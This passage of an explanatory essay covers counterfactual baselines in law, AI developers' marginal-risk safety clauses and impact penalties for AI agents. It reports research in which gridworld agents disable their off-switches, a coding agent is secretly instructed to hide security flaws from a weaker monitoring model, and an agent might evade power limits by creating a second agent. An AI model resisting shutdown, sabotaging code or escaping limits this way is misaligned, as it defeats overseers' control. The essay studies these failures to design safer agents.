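Participants learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals, and that the laboratories would have gassed all of them if nobody had run the experiment. In that sense death was the default, and a person who took the €10 left a mouse to die as it would have anyway. Falk and colleagues leave open whether a different framing would have changed participants' choices.

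A clear norm may weaken the excuse. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) report experiments on people who could turn down a profitable opportunity for ethical reasons, knowing that a competitor might take it instead. In the 2017 working-paper version, they reported that participants did not use the excuse when a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to act selfishly when no such norm existed and someone else could step in. In the published version, they say only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the excuse.

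If that is right, the developer's two claims may support each other in practice, though they are logically separate. Once "everyone does this" has weakened the norm against early release, "someone else would have done it" becomes easier to act on.

### How courts answer the two claims

Andrew Fastow went to prison for helping to hide losses as chief financial officer (CFO) of the energy company Enron. He later said, in an interview that Falk and colleagues quote, that if he had refused, the company would have found another CFO, "but that doesn't excuse it". He compared this reasoning to excusing a murder because someone else would have committed it. The excuse mostly fails in law too.

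American courts have long refused to clear two parties under the but-for test just because either one's act would have been enough to cause the harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), Minnesota's supreme court upheld a verdict against a railway whose fire had probably joined another, reasoning that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, now treats each act as a factual cause if it would have been enough by itself to cause the harm at that time. So if two untested models both produced the hacking program, neither developer could avoid liability by arguing that the other's model would have caused the harm anyway, although the clinic would still have to prove that each developer had been careless.

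A rival that merely stood ready did not cause the harm, but its readiness might affect how much the defendant owes. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a power company's live wire and died from the shock. New Hampshire's supreme court said that if the fall would probably have killed him anyway, the company would owe nothing, except perhaps for any suffering the shock had caused. If the fall would have crippled him, the damages would be based on his earning capacity in that condition. A developer would find this argument harder to use, because the boy was already falling, whereas a rival would still have had to decide to release its system.

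The best-known answer to "everyone does this" comes from *The T. J. Hooper*, another case from 1932. Tugs were towing barges of coal along the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. He granted that what is prudent is usually what is common. Custom therefore counts as evidence of reasonable care, but the court decides what care requires. (Courts have traditionally deferred more to custom when they judge doctors.)

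For an AI developer, the equivalent of the radio might be a security test that is cheap, available and known to work. Showing that nobody runs such a test wouldn't be enough to win the case. Industry custom can also count against a developer, which will look careless if it skips a test that most of its rivals run.

### Safety frameworks that look at rivals

Courts deal with the excuse after a harm. AI companies also use a version of it in advance, in the safety frameworks where they set out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a section on marginal risk. It considers what happens if a rival develops or releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only if it

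- judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support that claim.

A less prominent passage, on how OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, may matter more. One factor the group considers is "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models and whatever is publicly known about their safeguards. The framework does not apply the three conditions to this step, so a rival's careless release could influence an ordinary decision without any public adjustment.

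Fortune (2025) reported that the marginal-risk clause drew criticism when it appeared, and its wording may soon change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) said the company would revise the framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be good enough at hacking to reach Critical, the framework's top level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already under way. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 update. Readers who rely on the clause may want to check for a newer version.

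Anthropic has moved further in the same direction. From 2024, its Responsible Scaling Policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It could still choose to pause, and in November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

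The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires each signatory to decide whether the risks from its own model are acceptable. A signatory may do less testing if its model is at least about as safe as a reference model. The signatory must know enough about the reference model and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The reference model must also have either gone through the code's full assessment or been on the market before the code appeared, so a rival's reckless new release would not qualify.

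### When one developer's restraint achieves little

The case for marginal-risk clauses is strongest for misuse. Suppose 100 people want a model's help with an attack, and a rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards. A developer that blocks all 100 might stop only the five who don't think of switching, while its filters also turn away thousands of biology students. If customers leave for the rival as well, the developer loses money and influence to a careless competitor. OpenAI similarly warns in its framework that a rival's release could limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce risk.

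The argument is much weaker for harm that a model might do by itself. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that securing its research had brought "great cost and delays". The reasons it gave for these precautions concerned what its own models could do. A rival's release would not have made them unnecessary, because a rival's model breaking into one company doesn't stop OpenAI's model from breaking into another.

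OpenAI's third condition, which requires it to stay more protective than the other developer, limits a race to the bottom. Two developers that both have this clause can't undercut each other. But both can still lower their safeguards to just above those of a third developer that has no such policy. The least careful developer then sets the standard for everyone, which is the result Anthropic said it wanted to avoid.

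Developers also have to judge their rivals' safeguards, often from little public evidence, and they benefit commercially if those safeguards turn out to be poor. The framework's phrase "rigorously confirm" is demanding, but OpenAI's own leadership makes the final decision.

### Ten releases at two points each

Even an honest marginal test can fail when many developers pass it. Suppose that a rule allows any release that adds no more than 2 percentage points to the existing risk of a catastrophe. Ten developers release models in turn, and each adds exactly 2 points. The table compares this rule with one that limits the total added since the start to 5 points:

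| Release | Risk it adds | Total added since the start | 2-point marginal test | 5-point limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| Second | 2 | 4 | Pass | Pass |
| Third | 2 | 6 | Pass | Fail |
| Tenth | 2 | 20 | Pass | Fail |

All ten releases pass the marginal test without anyone cheating, yet together they add 20 points of risk. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the baseline rises with the risk it is supposed to measure.

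The philosopher Jonathan Glover described the same problem in 1975, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. The following week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit seems to have harmed anybody, but the villagers go as hungry as they did the first week.

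A marginal test can fail even more badly when the releases are redundant. Suppose the risk rises by 20 points if at least one of the ten developers releases, and further releases add nothing. When all ten have released, each can truthfully say its own restraint would have made no difference, even though together they raised the risk by 20 points. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. On that view, "it would have happened anyway" doesn't excuse the ten developers, though it gives each of them a reason to seek an agreement, because holding back lowers the risk only if the others do it too.

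### Fixing the baseline, and what that costs

One remedy is to compare every model with the same fixed starting point. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the EU code and a California law, already does this when it sorts models into tiers by how dangerous their capabilities are. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". A rival's release in 2026 can't change that comparison. But the tier measures only what the model can do, so OpenAI could still weigh rivals' models when it decides which safeguards are enough.

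A fixed baseline becomes less informative as it ages. If free tools in 2026 already give a novice most of this help, a new model can cross the 2021 line while adding almost nothing to what an attacker could get elsewhere. Strict safeguards would then inconvenience legitimate users for little gain in safety. Marginal-risk clauses are meant to deal with this situation, so giving them up has a real drawback.

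A limit on total risk is also unfair to developers who come late. In the table, the third developer fails even though it adds as much risk as the first, and it would fail even if it had added only 1.5 points. To make the limit fair, someone would have to divide the allowance among the developers, and no company can do that for its rivals.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by publishing both comparisons. In the example, the seventh developer would report that its model adds 2 points to the risk from models already available and brings the total since the start to 14. If it later moved the starting date forward, it would have to state the total measured from the old date, so that the 14 points didn't disappear from the next report.

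## Choosing the baseline for a penalty on an AI agent's side effects

When companies estimate marginal risk, they compare a whole model with a baseline. Engineers can also build a baseline into a single AI agent to prevent side effects, so that the agent loses reward for changing the world. Suppose a robot's only goal is to carry a box across a room quickly. It will walk through a vase in its way, because its goal includes nothing about vases. Its designers could add a rule about vases, but they would also need rules about lamps, cats and everything else in the room.

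An impact penalty replaces those rules with one general charge. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step

task reward − β × *d*(actual state, baseline state),

where *d* measures how far the world is from the baseline and the weight β sets how much that matters. They illustrate the weight with a robot that has to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the charge for breaking a vase outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through it, while the charge for breaking eggs is smaller than the reward for the omelette.

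### Three baselines

Researchers have mainly discussed three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had acted as it did until its latest step, and had then done nothing.

For example, after an hour the hands of a wall clock have moved, so the world differs from the starting state even if the agent never touched the clock. It does not differ from either inaction baseline, because the hands would have moved anyway.

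Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency*. They point out that each baseline assumes something about why the world suits people. The starting-state baseline assumes that people had already arranged things well when the agent began. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way make things go well, and the stepwise baseline assumes that people keep adjusting to whatever the agent does.

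### Two ways to measure the difference

The simplest measure is how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline state. But if the agent can't get back at all, the charge is the same whether it broke one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach. Let *R*(*x*; *s*) be how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *s*, from 0 (impossible) to 1. Then

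*d* = the average, over all states *s*, of max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(actual; *s*), 0).

For example, suppose a robot can be in either of two rooms and there are two vases, each whole or broken. That makes eight possible states. If we ignore travel time, the robot can reach all eight while both vases are whole, since it can always break them. Once it has broken one vase, it can no longer reach four of the states, and *d* is 0.5. Once it has broken both, it can no longer reach six, and *d* rises to 0.75.

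Turner and colleagues' measure, attainable utility preservation, looks at goals instead of states. The designers give the agent a set of extra goals, which it never pursues. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward the agent could expect from goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward for an action is then

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅),

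where *R* is now the task reward, λ is the weight and the sums run over the extra goals.

Suppose the extra goals are painting the vase and reaching the window, and the robot could earn 8 and 12 from them if it did nothing. If it takes a shortcut through the vase, it could earn 0 and 13. The differences add up to 9, which is divided by 20, the total it could earn after doing nothing, to give 0.45. With λ at 0.67, the usual setting in Turner and colleagues' tests, the penalty for the shortcut is 0.30.

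The extra goals don't have to resemble anything people want. In one test, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent the side effect, apparently because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others.

The robot also received a penalty for getting closer to the window, because Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses. They include gains to discourage a robot from avoiding shutdown. If people are about to switch a robot off, it will soon be unable to do anything if it does nothing to stop them. Compared with that, hiding in the factory is a large gain in ability, so a penalty only on losses would not discourage the robot from hiding.

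### Rescuing a vase and putting it back

A vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it falls off the end. An agent gets a reward of 1 for taking it off the belt. Suppose ten steps remain and the agent loses 0.3 for every step on which the vase differs from the baseline.

Under the inaction baseline, the vase stays on the belt and breaks. If the agent rescues the vase and leaves it off the belt, the outcome differs from the baseline on all ten steps, for a total penalty of 3. The agent does better if it takes the vase off the belt, collects its reward, and puts the vase back to be broken. With this behaviour, known as offsetting, the agent is penalised for only one step.

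Under the stepwise baseline, the agent pays for the rescue only once. At the next step it compares its action with doing nothing *from there*, and by then the vase is already safe. The totals are:

| What the agent does | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues it and keeps it safe | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Rescues it and puts it back | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |

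A smaller penalty would not stop the offsetting. If the penalty is *w* per step, the agent earns 1 − 10*w* by keeping the vase safe and 1 − *w* by putting it back, so putting it back earns more for any *w* above zero.

The stepwise figure for putting the vase back depends on the agent looking ahead. The vase is still whole when the agent sets it down on the belt. By the time it falls, it would fall even if the agent did nothing, so the fall adds no penalty. Both teams deal with this by simulating two futures in which the agent stays idle, one starting after the action and the other starting after doing nothing instead.

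The stepwise baseline also removes offsetting that people would want. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it doesn't reduce that penalty. Under attainable utility preservation, closing the door could even increase the penalty, because that also changes what would happen next.

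One proposed solution is to return to the inaction baseline and reward the agent for every step on which the task stays done. If the agent earned 0.4 for each step on which the vase was safe, keeping it safe for ten steps would earn 4 − 3 = 1, and putting it back after one step would earn only 0.1. Lindner and colleagues trace this idea to Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, and object that a continuing reward gives the agent a reason to stop people from switching it off. The reward might also be large enough to outweigh other damage, and some tasks have no point of completion.

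Lindner and colleagues would prefer a baseline that separates the results of the task from the steps taken to achieve them. The agent should leave a rescued vase safe, since that was the point of the task, but close a door it opened only to get to the shop. This distinction seems right, but drawing it requires a causal model of the task, and they leave open how to do it for tasks without a clear goal.

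In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest that an agent should often undo temporary changes soon afterwards but be much more careful about undoing old ones, because people may have come to rely on them. For example, a robot that built a footbridge last year shouldn't take it down to restore the original riverbank.

### Taking a customer's sushi

The starting state is the easiest baseline to record, and it prevents offsetting in the vase example because the vase was whole at the start. Its weakness is that other people change the world too. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish.

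Nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten the sushi, so agents that used either relative reachability or attainable utility with that state as the baseline took the sushi off the belt. Blocking changes that other people want is called interference. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result and 0 is interference, these agents scored 0, while an agent with no penalty at all scored 0.8. With either inaction baseline, the agents left the sushi alone and scored close to 1.

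The changes could matter much more outside a restaurant. An agent that manages a hospital's beds and is penalized for any difference from Monday morning would have a reason to stop patients from going home.

### When doing nothing causes a crash

Both inaction baselines work best when doing nothing is safe, as it usually is for a cleaning robot. But as Lindner and colleagues point out, doing nothing is unsafe for a car on a motorway, which will probably crash if the software stops steering. The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, which restarts from the moving car at every step, but the ordinary inaction baseline also has it if the software takes over from a human driver at full speed.

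A crash is a bad baseline because almost any damage is small by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road with coffee inside. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash that spills the coffee, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. A measure that penalizes gains has the opposite problem. It counts careful driving as a large impact, because staying on the road preserves a great deal that a crash would destroy.

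For a self-driving car, the baseline could be a safer version of "doing nothing", such as following the road or pulling over safely. But someone would have to define safe inaction for every task, which takes expert knowledge and gives up some of the generality that made impact penalties attractive. Software agents also need a safe way to do nothing, because stopping halfway through a bank transfer or a database update can do more damage than finishing or never starting.

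### From gridworlds to coding agents

Turner and colleagues tested several combinations of baseline and measure in five gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. The agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet that was none of its business. The results were:

| Penalty | Baseline | What the agent did wrong |
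|---|---|---|
| None | None | Wedged the crate, bumped into the person, disabled the off-switch |
| Attainable utility | Starting state | Disabled the off-switch, blocked the pallet |
| Attainable utility | Inaction | Put the vase back |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Nothing |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Stepwise inaction | Disabled the off-switch |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Disabled the off-switch, put the vase back |

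Relative reachability probably did worse because of its baseline and because it penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their choices for both. The clean result in the fourth row came from an agent that had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error, and compared actions only one step at a time, still disabled the off-switch.

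These results are best read as demonstrations of how a penalty can go wrong, since they come from grid worlds, which are simpler than a real factory. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used much larger simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life and found that a single randomly generated extra goal was enough to prevent many side effects. Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines it with a penalty for losses only, the choice that let agents disable the off-switch in the earlier tests.

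Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, also applied the idea to an agent built on a language model. They had a coding agent write three fixes for each of 300 software problems and used the fix on which it had spent the least effort as the baseline. In just over half the cases, they secretly told the agent to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. A weaker model scored each fix in ten reviews, and the penalty was the total difference between the fix's scores and the baseline's. The penalty's weight rose whenever the system chose a flawed fix and fell when it chose a sound one.

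With a target of 5%, the system chose flawed fixes 5.0% of the time, compared with 55.0% when it always took the most thorough fix. But it lost most of the benefit of the extra effort, solving only 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29.0% for the most thorough fixes and 12.0% for the baseline alone. The method also requires checking afterwards whether each chosen fix was flawed. The baseline was safe because the researchers had never told the agent to sabotage it, but in real use somebody would have to find a baseline that can be trusted.

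It is unclear whether any deployed system uses an impact penalty. The published tests use simulated worlds, games and benchmarks, and companies do not disclose everything about their training. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) points out that common methods of training on human or AI feedback combine every norm into one learned score. A single score does not guarantee that an agent will keep its impact low when doing so conflicts with its task.

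Developers often use a related penalty when they train language models with reinforcement learning. They penalize the model for straying from the behaviour of an earlier version. This limits what the model writes, not the effects of that writing on the world. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that such a rule could fail to control a very capable agent. They found some supporting evidence when they trained a language model, but thought the systems of the time were too weak to show the failure precisely.

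Even with a perfect baseline, a measure of change needs some idea of which changes matter. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for every kilogram of waste. It might choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Naiff and Goel describe an extreme case in which an agent calculates that its actions will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass moved, killing everybody on Earth would be trivial in comparison.

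The other problem is choosing the penalty's weight. Engineers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good weights may be very narrow, so one reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

### Definitions of harm that need a default

An impact penalty discourages change, but people usually care about harm. Two recent definitions of harm also depend on a default, but they differ on what kind of default to use.

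*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm relative to a default *utility*, a level of well-being. Roughly, an event harms a person if it causes that person to end up below the default. In one example, a self-driving car carrying a man called Bob detects a stationary car 8 seconds ahead. The rules give Bob 10 seconds to take over after an alert, which is too long, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely. Bob says he could have found a way out if the car had alerted him.

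For illustration, suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.6 after hitting the fence and 0.2 after a collision. If the default is 0.2, because a collision was coming, the car did not harm him. If the default is 1, his utility of 0.6 is below it, and the dispute is whether the car caused that by failing to alert him.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default *action*, or a default policy for choosing actions. In a simple case without uncertainty, the harm is

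max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility).

If the default action is to do nothing, the harm to Bob is max(0, 0.2 − 0.6), which is zero. If the default is to alert him, and he would then have escaped, the harm is 0.4.

Richens and colleagues object that the rival definition counts too much as harm, since an action can cause an outcome below the default utility without seeming harmful. They consider its stricter version almost the same as their own, except that it takes the largest harm over every possible default action and then applies a cut-off. A default action is probably easier for an engineer to use, because an agent can simulate it, but a default utility seems more natural in a dispute about what someone was entitled to. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who dies because a diagnostic system missed a tumour. The family compares this outcome with what a human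 doctor would have found, while the hospital compares it with the results of a policy that is more accurate overall. Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition can represent this disagreement, even though it can't settle it.

Beckers and colleagues also give an example that poses a problem for an inaction baseline. A military drone aims at a rebel camp but hits a refugee camp that the rebels were about to attack. The refugees would have died either way, so once the time of the rebels' planned attack has passed, the world looks much as it would have if the drone had done nothing. Most people would still say that the drone harmed the refugees. Beckers and colleagues reach the same answer by asking what actually caused the deaths, as courts do when someone else was ready to cause the same harm.

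Measuring harm against a default can be useful in training. Engineers often penalise an agent for breaking a safety limit, but a car that starts in a skid may break the limit whatever it does. *Do no harm* (2024) proposes limiting counterfactual harm instead, which is how much worse the agent made things than they would have been under the default.

### When a loss becomes a catastrophe

A robot that knocks over a vase has made things worse, but nobody would call that a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use two reference values to tell the difference. The baseline value, *B*, is how good the future would be, by the designer's standards, if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value, *O*, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. (Technically, it comes from the probability distribution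 with the shortest computer program among those unrelated to human preferences.) An agent with expected value *V* is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

*V* ≤ η*O* + (1 − η)*B*.

Marklund and colleagues explain *O* with the computer game Minecraft, in which a player might spend years building a city. If every block in the world were suddenly randomized, the city would be gone. That would be a catastrophe for the player but not the worst possible outcome, which might be a city full of giant spiders built to terrify him. They chose this standard because they worry about AI that is indifferent to people rather than malicious.

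In the worked example, a person moves around a 48-by-48 grid towards better squares. *B* is about 7.8 and *O* is 0, so an agent is half-catastrophic if its expected value is 3.9 or less. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good position the person has already reached, and the other 3.7 comes from the progress they would go on to make. An agent that froze the world would therefore score 4.1, which is 47% of the way from *B* to *O*, so perfectly preserving the starting state could be nearly half a catastrophe by this standard.

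Because *V* is an average, it can be high even when there is a chance of disaster. An agent design with a 95% chance of a future worth 8.5 and a 5% chance of losing everything (a value of 0) averages about 8.1, which is better than the baseline. Anyone who uses the definition should also look at the range of outcomes. *B* depends on what everybody else would do without the agent, so the same agent looks better if the world would go badly without it, as with marginal risk.

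Marklund and colleagues compare their baseline with one that the researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021, which is how well things would go if the agent always handed its decisions to a human. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2019), an earlier algorithm of hers occasionally delegates an action to an adviser, which lets it learn in an environment with traps, meaning mistakes it could never recover from.

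For driving, this baseline is much better than doing nothing, because a human driver would at least steer. An agent can meet it just by always delegating to the human. But the baseline is only as high as the human's ability, and Bob had 8 seconds. For a task that no person can do well, an agent could beat the baseline and still do badly. The comparison also has to use actual outcomes, because an agent that relied on the human's reports could score well by misleading that person.

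### What would happen and what ought to happen

An inaction baseline records what *would* happen without the agent. When people judge a cause, their idea of the normal course of events also includes what *ought* to happen, as the experiments on norms found. An agent can therefore have no impact by its designers' measure and still be what people blame, as in these invented cases:

| Case | What would happen if the robot did nothing | What ought to happen | Penalty under the inaction baseline |
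|---|---|---|---|
| A gardening robot never waters the flowers | The flowers die | The robot waters them | None |
| A museum robot stops a thief | The thief takes a painting | The painting stays | Charged |
| A restaurant robot takes a customer's dish | The customer eats | The customer eats | Charged |

The gardening robot is like the hired gardener whose failure to water the flowers counts as a cause of their death, yet it receives no penalty. The museum robot is penalized for doing its job, and only its task reward can offset the penalty. The penalty matches ordinary judgment only in the restaurant, where what would happen and what ought to happen are the same. The claim that people would judge these robots as they judge a human gardener or a thief is an inference, since the experiments on norms did not involve impact penalties.

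Designers could include the duties in the baseline by comparing the gardening robot with a conscientious one that waters the flowers every day. The penalty would then apply to neglect. But they would have to write down what a conscientious robot does in every situation, which is close to the list of rules they were trying to avoid. The penalty would also be harder to check, because a high one could mean either that the robot changed a lot or that it broke a rule.

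It is usually better to keep the baseline factual and put duties into the task reward, where others can see and debate them. The main exception is a task like driving, where choosing a safe baseline requires deciding what a careful driver ought to do.

The choice of baseline also affects how to read a company's claims. If the maker of the gardening robot reports "no side effects", that could be true by the maker's own measure even if every flower in the garden is dead.

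### Questions to ask about a baseline

Suppose that a clinic wants an AI agent to move its patient records to a new server, and that the engineers plan to use an impact penalty. They could ask:

1. **What would happen if the agent stopped right now?** Halfway through the move, doctors might have no records at all. A safer baseline than doing nothing would be to switch back to the old server. The engineers should stop the agent at random moments in a trial and see what breaks.
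2. **What will other people change in the meantime?** Doctors will add notes and correct mistakes while the agent works. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may have a reason to block them, so the trial should include people who are using the records.
3. **What does the agent do after it has earned its reward?** A trial that ends as soon as the records arrive would miss an agent that then moves them back.
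4. **Which temporary changes should it undo?** If it opened a port in the firewall for the transfer, it should close it again, and a stepwise baseline gives it no reason to.
5. **Does the penalty cover gains in power?** An agent that gives itself an administrator's password has lost nothing, so a charge for losses alone would miss it. Naiff and Goel add that an agent may get round limits on its own power by creating a second agent, because some measures count only what the first one can do.
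6. **What is the agent supposed to do that the baseline leaves out?** If it notices that the backups have failed and tells nobody, it has changed nothing. The task reward should cover that duty.
7. **Would another baseline change the result?** The engineers can score the same trial against two baselines. If one design wins under the first and loses under the second, they should report both results and explain which baseline suits the clinic.
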